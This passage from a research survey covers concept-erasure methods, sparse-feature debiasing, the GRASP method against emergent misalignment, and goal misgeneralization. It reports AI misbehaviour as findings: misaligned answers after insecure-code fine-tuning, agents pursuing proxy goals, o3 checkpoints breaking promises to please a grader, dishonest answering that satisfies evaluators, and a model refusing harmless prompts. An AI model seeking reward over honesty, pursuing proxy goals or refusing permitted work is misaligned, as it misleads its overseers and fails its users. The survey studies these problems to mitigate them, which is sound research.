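These results undermine a common test of reliance, amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a concept from the activations and check whether performance drops. INLP lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had never used the concept, so a drop can come from damage to the task features alone.

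### Erasing a concept without a probe

*LEACE* (2023) avoids training a probe. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

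Here E[h] is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the formula removes a single direction. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

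Erasure is a better test of reliance when it removes less, because it does less damage to the model. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older, cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so a test using it would have greatly overstated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

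LEACE was less successful at making a classifier fair. The researchers used it to erase gender from BERT's representations of professional biographies. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

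He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain how this can happen. Suppose that half of the people in a dataset are nurses, that 90% of the nurses are women and that 90% of the professors are men. If the profession and gender coordinates are always exactly 1 or −1, LEACE sets the gender coordinate to zero and changes the profession coordinate to profession − 0.8 × gender:

| Person | Profession coordinate before | After LEACE |
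|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.8 |
| Female professor | −1 | −1.8 |
| Male professor | −1 | −0.2 |

Women and men now both average zero on the profession coordinate, as LEACE guarantees. Among nurses, however, the coordinate now predicts gender perfectly, although it carried no information about gender before the erasure. The common groups have also moved close to the boundary, where a little noise would cause mistakes. This damage comes from the real difference in average profession between women and men, not from a badly trained probe. The only way to equalise the averages is to distort the coordinate.

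He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a two-valued task and a two-valued concept are correlated, a representation that retains any linear signal for the task can't hide the concept both in the whole population and within each task class. The theorem also covers erasers designed to preserve the task signal.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the averages only within each class. In the nurse example, it leaves the profession coordinate unchanged and replaces the gender coordinate with 0.8 × profession, so the result contains only as much information about gender as profession does. This is closer to the goal of removing a shortcut, since a classifier that ignores gender should give male and female nurses the same average score.

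He and colleagues tested both versions on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had looked successful because a classifier trained to find tubes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. The task-conditional version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier lost under ordinary LEACE, and left tubes about as detectable within each diagnosis.

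The task-conditional version requires labels for both task and concept. It also needs examples of all four combinations, so it can't be fitted when the concept perfectly predicts the task label. Both versions remove only linear information, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.

### Examples from outside the task

Another way to keep the task out of the concept direction is to define the concept with separate examples. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, collect a small set of images with and without the concept, and train the network to make the two kinds hard to tell apart. The training objective is:

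minimise L + γ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖²

Here L is the ordinary loss, γ sets the strength of the penalty and vₖ is the direction that a regularised linear probe finds for the concept at layer k. If the activations at that layer contain no information about the concept, the probe's weights shrink to zero. The network could also shrink these weights by rescaling its activations, so a normalisation step keeps the scale of the activations fixed.

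The main experiment trained networks on handwritten digits with striped backgrounds, using a different stripe angle for each digit. The stripes predicted every training label, but the test digits had no stripes. With the penalty on only the last layer before the output, two small networks reached test accuracies of up to 98%, while a third network reached 84%. The third network's middle layers were much wider than its last one, and adding a penalty to the widest middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98%.

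Klochkov and colleagues recommend penalising most of the layers just before a sharp reduction in width. They suggest that this narrowing mixes the concept with useful features, making it harder to remove cleanly later. In a deeper network, penalising four such layers gave a test accuracy of about 91%. Penalising three other layers gave 19.7%, despite perfect training accuracy, so a bad choice of layers can leave the shortcut almost intact.

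The concept examples don't have to resemble the task closely. Using striped and plain letters instead of digits lowered accuracy by only about three points, even though the network never saw a digit without stripes in that version. The method avoids the problem in the nurse example because the stripes in the concept set have no connection with the digit labels. Someone still has to know that stripes are the problem, and collecting suitable examples may be harder for a concept such as gender, which affects many other features of a text.

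Medical images pose a similar difficulty because lesions often appear together with other abnormalities. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, paste lesions onto one set of healthy images and healthy tissue onto another, so that the two sets differ mainly in the lesion. They name the relevant concepts and train the network to align its activations with the resulting directions, rather than to remove or suppress those concepts.

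### Letting a person choose the features

The methods so far require designers to name the spurious concept before they start. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, which lets a person discover the concept by inspecting the network. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into features.

The training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession label perfectly. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations learned mostly to predict gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9% of the time.

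SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much setting each sparse feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with the largest effects. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using passages of general text that activate it strongly and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features judged irrelevant to the task to zero. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67, including some that promote words associated with women.
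4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biased data with those features still removed.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The final version was nearly as good as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it used none. The person's judgement supplied information that perfectly correlated data can't provide. That judgement also compared well with automatic selection. When the researchers used balanced data to find and remove the 55 features that most influenced gender accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.9% without retraining. Doing the same with neurons gave 41.5%.

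In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared SHIFT with other methods on the same dataset and two larger models. Their own method, CircuitLasso, finds influential features with sparse linear regression instead of estimating the effect of removing each one. A person still picks out the features related to gender. These are the worst-group accuracies:

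| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Linear probing of sparse features | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |

Without retraining, SHIFT was much weaker on the larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, it brought gender accuracy down to 51.6%, but profession accuracy was only 72.8%. The original classifier had probably given little weight to the profession features because gender predicted every label. Removing gender then left a classifier that barely used either kind of feature, and retraining helped it use profession better.

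SHIFT's advantage over simpler methods also disappeared on the largest model, where all four methods in the last rows scored between 90.3% and 91.5%. They differed mainly in running time. Excluding the time a person spent reading features, CircuitLasso with retraining took 125 seconds and SHIFT with retraining took 1,056 seconds.

Having a person read features is slow, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead. After the researchers refined its instructions, its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to miss features related to a concept, which matters if a missed feature lets the classifier keep using gender.

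### Whether sparse features are stable enough

SHIFT depends on the autoencoder having a separate feature for the spurious concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, different runs shared only 30% of their features.

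The proportion of stable features depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across runs when 64 were active at once, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were. Two people using SHIFT on the same classifier could therefore choose from quite different lists of features.

This may matter less than it appears from the percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports a large comparison across models and autoencoder types. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while unstable features had little individual effect. The unstable features also reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across autoencoders, although each autoencoder divided it up differently.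 SHIFT selects features by their effect on the classifier, so it probably selects mostly stable ones. If a concept occupies several unstable features, removing the whole subspace would be safer than picking features individually.

Autoencoders can also learn their own shortcuts. If two features often occur together, an autoencoder can use fewer active features by merging the general one into the specific one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may respond only to short words starting with S. Removing that feature would then leave part of the concept in the model.

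*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tries to break up these co-occurrences by replacing 30% of the words with dots while training the autoencoders. It evaluates them with an automated version of SHIFT, which scores how much of the gap between a biased classifier and an ideal one closes when the spurious features are removed. With 160 active features, masking raised the score from 8.4 to 20.2 out of 100 on a small Pythia model and from 28.5 to 32.8 on Gemma-2-2B. With fewer active features, the effect was mixed. Even the best score leaves about two thirds of the gap, so the near-perfect results in the biographies experiment may be due in large part to retraining and careful human judgement.

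### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

Sometimes nobody suspects the spurious concept in advance. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case called emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions about ethics or personal advice.

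Gilligan-Lee and colleagues interpret it as shortcut learning. The people who made the training data asked another model for code with hidden vulnerabilities, as if from someone trying to conceal bad intentions. Every example therefore combined the task of writing insecure code with a malicious persona. Let x be a prompt, y a response and p a persona. The model's behaviour is then a mixture over personas:

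P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

Before fine-tuning, the probability of each persona depends on the prompt. A question from a child might call for a teacher, and a question about security might call for an engineer. Fine-tuning on data with only one persona raises that persona's probability on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code.

Betley and colleagues' control experiment supports this account. When the same insecure code came with an educational purpose, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. The task was the same in both cases, so the misalignment must have come from the framing.

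### Identifying the persona and blocking it

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed a method called GRASP, which finds the persona without labels and then prevents fine-tuning from strengthening it. It uses LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that adds a small correction ΔW to each of many weight matrices. GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each correction ΔW, use singular value decomposition to find its strongest component. This consists of an input direction v, which the matrix reads from, and an output direction u, which it writes to.
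3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, remove the part of each gradient g that lies along this component, replacing g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The theory treats the first fine-tune as a sum of the gradients from N examples, each with a persona part and a task part. It makes three assumptions:

- **Coherence:** the persona part is αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ for every example i, so all examples push the weights in the same direction and only the strength αᵢ varies.
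- **Task complexity:** the average task part, μ_T, is spread fairly evenly over r_T directions. For example, insecure code includes many kinds of vulnerability. The rest of the task part is random variation of typical size at most τ.
- **Surprise:** the average persona strength, ᾱ, is much larger than both ‖μ_T‖ and τ/√N. The argument is that the original model already has some skill at coding but doesn't expect code to come with a malicious persona, so learning the persona requires larger changes.

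The first theorem says that the strongest component (u, v) of ΔW then approximates the persona's component:

|u·u_S| × |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

A value of 1 would be a perfect match. The bound holds because of how the parts add up over N examples. The persona contributes Nᾱ along a single direction, the task contributes at most N‖μ_T‖/√r_T along any direction, and the random variation grows only as √N. If the persona is twice as strong as the task and the task is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8 for a very large dataset.

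According to the second theorem, projecting out this component removes nearly all of the persona part of later gradients, with an error that shrinks under the same conditions. The projection removes at most a fraction of order 1/√r_T of the average task part, because it affects only one of the task's many directions.

In practice, the surprise assumption held only loosely. In one experiment, the strongest component was on average about 72% as long as ΔW, and the remainder was about 70% as long. If the strongest component is the persona and the remainder is the task, the persona was about as strong as the task rather than much stronger. The corrections in that experiment had at most 16 directions each, so the theorem would guarantee a match of only about 0.5. The real match could be much better, but only the experiments can show whether it is.

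Because of the surprise assumption, GRASP treats the strongest and most coherent change in the fine-tune as spurious and blocks it, whether or not anyone wanted it. If a company fine-tuned a model to adopt an unusual style, GRASP might block that style. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions before removing them, which again relies on human judgement.

### What GRASP achieved

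In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. They asked it eight general questions 100 times each and measured how often its answers were misaligned. They also measured how often it wrote insecure code on 1,000 new coding prompts, since that was the task it was supposed to learn.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code |
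|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | Not given | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | Not given | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), an earlier method, removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. The "labelled direction" rows use GRASP's projection, but with a direction calculated from answers that a judge labelled as aligned or misaligned.

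GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. None of the 800 answers was misaligned, so the true rate on these questions is probably below about 0.4%. Using the labelled direction worked at first, but misalignment returned during the second pass through the data, perhaps because the model learned the persona along other directions. With GRASP, misalignment had not returned after three passes.

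The other two experiments used a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one, the training data contained subtly bad medical advice, and the researchers wanted the model to learn this style on medical questions without becoming misaligned elsewhere. In the other, the training data were financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The researchers measured whether the model's answers on topics such as immigration and healthcare became more right-leaning, and had another model rate the substance of its financial advice.

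| Method | Misaligned answers | Medical style, 0–5 | Right-leaning answers | Financial content, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Not given | Not given | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

In the medical experiment, GRASP reduced misaligned answers about fivefold, from 2.7% to 0.5% of 800, though the counts are small (about 22 and 4). In the political experiment, it cut the shift to the right from 0.137 to 0.061. Ordinary fine-tuning in that experiment also damaged the financial skill it was meant to teach. GRASP recovered only part of the loss, and its financial content was still much worse than the original model's.

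### Removing the correlation and keeping the concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for removing the spurious correlation rather than the concept itself. The original model may have good uses for the concept. For instance, a model that reviews code for deliberate sabotage may need to represent malicious intent. Ablation sets the concept's activation to zero, which eliminates both existing uses and any that fine-tuning would add. GRASP holds uᵀWv, the strength of the connection in each weight matrix W, close to its original value, so existing uses can continue but fine-tuning can't easily add new ones along that component.

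The ablation methods in the second table test this argument, because they use directions found in the same way as GRASP's. The results for ablation when answering support it. This method reduced misalignment slightly more than GRASP, but the medical style score fell to 1.18, and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP. Removing the direction evidently disrupted behaviour that the fine-tune was meant to teach.

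Ablation during fine-tuning fits the argument less well. It scored 2.85 on medical style, better than GRASP's 2.28, so removing the concept from the activations doesn't always harm the task. It left more misalignment, 1.3% against 0.5%, but the difference was about six answers. In the political experiment, GRASP did better than both kinds of ablation on both measures.

GRASP also intervened in more places than the ablations did, which could explain some of its advantage. It acted on seven weight matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, while the ablations acted on the activations of ten selected layers. Applying both methods at the same layers would separate the effect of the method from the effect of intervening in more places.

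Preserving the original model's use of a concept is desirable only if that use was legitimate. GRASP prevents fine-tuning from adding to a shortcut but doesn't remove one the model already has. For example, the Qwen model that Merzouk and colleagues trained already refused many harmless prompts before latent adversarial training made it refuse nearly all of them. GRASP might have limited the increase, but nothing in the method would lower the refusal rate below its starting level.

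## Goal misgeneralization

A classifier that relies on a shortcut mislabels a picture, but an agent that relies on one may take a long series of competent actions towards the wrong goal. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent tries actions in an environment and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. If the agent stops earning reward when the environment changes, it may have lost its skills, or it may have kept them and be using them to pursue a goal other than the reward it was trained on.

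Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of skilled agents pursuing the wrong goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition compares the probability that a mixture of goal-directed agents would produce an agent's path τ through an environment, p_agt(τ), with the probability that a mixture of unoptimised policies would, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is higher than p_dev(τ) on average. Because the definition concerns only behaviour, an agent can satisfy it without having any activation that represents a goal, in which case there would be no such activation to perturb.

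### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. The coin is the core feature and the end of the level is the spurious one. Both are in the same place in every training level, so going to either earns the same reward.

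The share of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it is looking for coins, because a coin may lie on the agent's route. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may exist only because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

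When Langosco and colleagues broke the correlation by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within only the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Other proxies were harder to remove. In a maze game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random points in a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them made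 sense. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agents still collected every key before opening the remaining chests.

### What perturbing the coin would teach

To perturb concepts in CoinRun, a researcher would first look for directions in the agent's activations that represent "coin" and "end of level". Reinforcement learning has no labels to hold fixed, so the nearest equivalent is to perturb the activations along these directions while leaving the game unchanged, with the real coin still at the end. The predictions below come from the training objective and the earlier linear model, not from an experiment on CoinRun.

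If the perturbation targets the end of the level and the agent finds its way by looking for the end wall, the perturbation will lower its reward, and the agent can recover that reward by looking for the coin instead. This would support the core-feature hypothesis. However, further tests by Langosco and colleagues suggested that their agent had learned to move right, not to move towards a wall. An agent that always heads right and dodges obstacles uses neither the wall concept nor the coin concept, so perturbing the end of the level would not lower its reward, and training would not correct its behaviour.

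In CoinRun, heading right is nearly always a good policy, so an agent can be completely stable under concept perturbations by ignoring the concepts. Waterbirds has this problem to a lesser degree, because a network that labeled every training image a landbird would misclassify 23% of them.

Perturbing the coin direction would do harm, because the agent would learn to ignore the signal it ought to follow. If the perturbation makes a coin seem to appear halfway through a level while the real one is still at the end, the agent wastes time by chasing the false coin.

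With uniform perturbation, the result depends on the scale of the two activations. Suppose a linear head uses both, they are perfectly correlated, and the one for the end of the level varies twice as much as the one for the coin. Of all the heads that make the same predictions in training, the smallest under each penalty divides its reliance as follows:

| Perturbation budget | Ratio of weights, end to coin | Ratio of influence on the score |
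|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| l2 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| l-infinity | All on the end | All from the end |

An agent that had relied only on the end would start to use the coin a little under l1 or l2, which is an improvement. An agent that had relied only on the coin would shift most of its reliance to the end. Either agent would then head for the end when the two pointed in different directions. If the coin's activation had the larger scale, the agent would head for the coin instead.

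A counterfactual perturbation would change the agent's activations to represent the coin in a new place, and training would reward the agent for going there. That should teach the right goal, for the same reason that placing coins at random did. But moving the real coin is much easier, because with a perturbation the altered activations would have to stay consistent as the agent moved, and the game would have to reward the agent for reaching a coin that wasn't there.

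Finding the directions is also difficult. Every picture of the end of a training level includes a coin, so comparing pictures with and without the end gives a direction that combines the end and the coin. Separating them requires pictures of coins away from the end. These pictures don't need rewards, which could be an advantage when developers can collect observations but can't let an agent practise. That advantage doesn't apply in CoinRun, because anyone who can draw such pictures can also build levels like them.

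Researchers also have to choose which part of the agent to perturb. The agents in these experiments had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies: the critic's estimates depended on a location, while the actor's choices depended on a direction. Perturbing an "end of level" concept in the critic could therefore leave the actor's reason for running right unchanged.

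### Goals that persist through later training

Developers often train an agent on several goals in turn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how an earlier goal affects a later one. Each goal was to find one object in a small maze, such as a red cross. The 12 possible objects combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second.

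The researchers then tested each agent in 276 new environments, one for each pair from a set of 24 objects, including objects with a new colour or shape. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first.

The agents mostly chose consistently between such objects, although nothing in the training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score A − score B), where σ is the logistic function. A difference of 1 corresponds to choosing A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

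In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two results are compatible if the choices depend on how noticeable a particular colour or shape is. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses were the most influential feature and black was the least.

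Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it would have alone. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that already works leaves little training signal for learning others.

They explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by a few numbers, such as the value of each feature, and simulates how training changes them. For a single goal object that the agent reaches with probability p, the simulated training maximises:

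J = p + τh(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy of reaching or not reaching the object, which is highest at p = 0.5, and τ controls how far the agent stays from perfect performance (it is unrelated to the path τ above). In a simple version, the object's value is the sum of its feature values and p is σ(value). J is then highest when the value equals 1/τ. With τ = 0.25, training raises the goal's value to 4, at which the agent reaches it 98% of the time, and then stops. If all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero, the results are:

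| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, red already supplies half of the required value when the second stage begins, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to diamond, and the cross keeps its value. The agent would therefore prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond, even though it trained on diamonds most recently. These numbers are only an illustration and leave out the greater influence of shape, but they reproduce how earlier goals persist and limit the learning of new ones, including the effect of reversing the order.

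They also show how reliance can persist without any special mechanism. The linear head discussed earlier had a single best solution, so it ended up there wherever it started. Here many combinations of feature values earn the same reward, so training stops at one close to where it began. If perturbation training strengthened the wrong goal, later training would leave it in place unless pursuing that goal began to reduce reward. The experiments used small networks in small mazes, so they don't show how strong this effect is in larger agents.

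### Choosing levels by regret

Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position was the problem, so they could randomise it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that doesn't require researchers to know the proxy in advance. Like perturbation training, the method uses an adversary, but this one changes the training levels instead of the agent's representations.

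Ordinary RL maximises the average return, where the return is the total reward with later rewards discounted. Suppose the return lies between 0 and 1, and that levels which distinguish the true goal from a proxy make up only a fraction α of training and a fraction β of deployment. In each of these levels, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. Since training is never perfect, assume it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

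The paper's first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short in deployment. For example, suppose the goals differ on 1% of training levels (α = 0.01) and 99% of deployment levels (β = 0.99), with C = 0.5 and ε = 0.02. A policy that ignores the true goal can then be acceptable in training yet fall more than 0.495 short in deployment.

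Regret measures the shortfall in a particular level θ:

regret(π, θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of policy π in θ)

An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the adversary can keep placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment. In the example, such a policy would lose at most 0.02. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with regret of at most ε on the worst level therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.

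The first theorem is consistent with the large benefit from placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. The theorem shows that ordinary training can allow a bad policy, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. That depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

Regret also differs from the loss that an adversary maximises in latent adversarial training. An adversary that only looks for levels where the agent earns little might keep choosing ones where the coin is behind a wall that no agent can cross, and the agent would learn nothing about whether to pursue coins. These levels have no regret, because no other policy would do better. The paper shows that maximising the worst-case return can leave room for goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward to any policy. Similarly, an adversary that perturbs activations can raise the loss by destroying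 the information needed for the answer.

In experiments with grid-world mazes, agents trained on a fixed random mixture of levels misgeneralized. Regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often. They still failed sometimes, partly because the level with the highest regret is hard to find. The theoretical guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the highest regret.

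Abdel Sadek and colleagues also make two assumptions that matter outside games: developers can train the agent in levels that separate the goals, and the reward in those levels favours the true goal. If no such level is available before deployment, regret can't distinguish the goals. If the reward in those levels is wrong, the adversary will train the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

### When good behaviour fits more than one goal

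The same behaviour can come from different combinations of goals and beliefs. An agent that runs to the end of every level may value the end itself, or it may value coins and believe that coins are always at the end. Training levels with the coin at the end can't distinguish these agents. The agents also need different corrections, because the second already has the right goal and only needs to learn that coins can be elsewhere.

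In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a result about this kind of ambiguity for AI systems that answer questions. They model the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph showing which variables affect which others, what the agent observes and what determines its reward. In their example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature against the reports, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

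The developers want the system to report its own best guess about the sunshine. A system that instead predicts which answer the evaluators would accept may earn the same reward in training. The two approaches give different answers when the evaluators are mistaken and the system's best guess is correct. Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour guarantees an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

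The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how often training will produce dishonest agents. A network's learning biases might favour honesty. Concept perturbation may also fall outside the theorem, because it acts on the activations as well as the behaviour. But a researcher would still have to identify which direction represents the system's own belief about the sunshine and which represents its prediction of the evaluators' verdict. The belief and the prediction would nearly always agree in ordinary training data.

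### Reward as a shortcut

For a language model, the proxy may be the grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from earning a high reward, which a model can do without any concept of a grader.

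The researchers measured it by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set stated the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, from a run without safety training.

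| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This tests reliance in the sense used for classifiers, since it changes one belief and checks whether the action changes. Across 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as double quotes over single ones, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preference over another authority's more often. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the checkpoints' choices between them changed comparatively little during training.

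Højmark and colleagues left the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve stated preferences or recognise a test. In one of their examples, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so a reward-seeking model can still get a good score on a test of reward-seeking.

The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, it isn't clear which part of o3's training produced the increase.

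RL can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes a trait's average in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In RL, reward replaces reproductive success. If a CoinRun agent succeeds in 60% of episodes, and success always means both getting the coin and reaching the end, each trait has a covariance of 0.24 with success, so selection favours both equally. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models the researchers trained with GRPO, a common RL algorithm.

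Reward-seeking has an extra advantage over most hitchhiking traits because it can work in every training environment. Invariant risk minimization rejects a feature if its link to the label changes between environments, but the link between pleasing the grader and being rewarded never changes during training. Adding more varied environments, the usual remedy for a shortcut, would weaken a habit such as "go right" but could strengthen one such as "work out what the grader wants".

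*Physics of RL*, a blog post, studies this possibility in a mathematical model. Each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a local strategy suited to that environment. Whichever earns more reward becomes more common, and both improve with practice. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly between environments. With 10 environments, each local strategy can be practiced at most 1,000 times, but with 1,000 environments, at most 10 times. A skill that transferred perfectly between environments could benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

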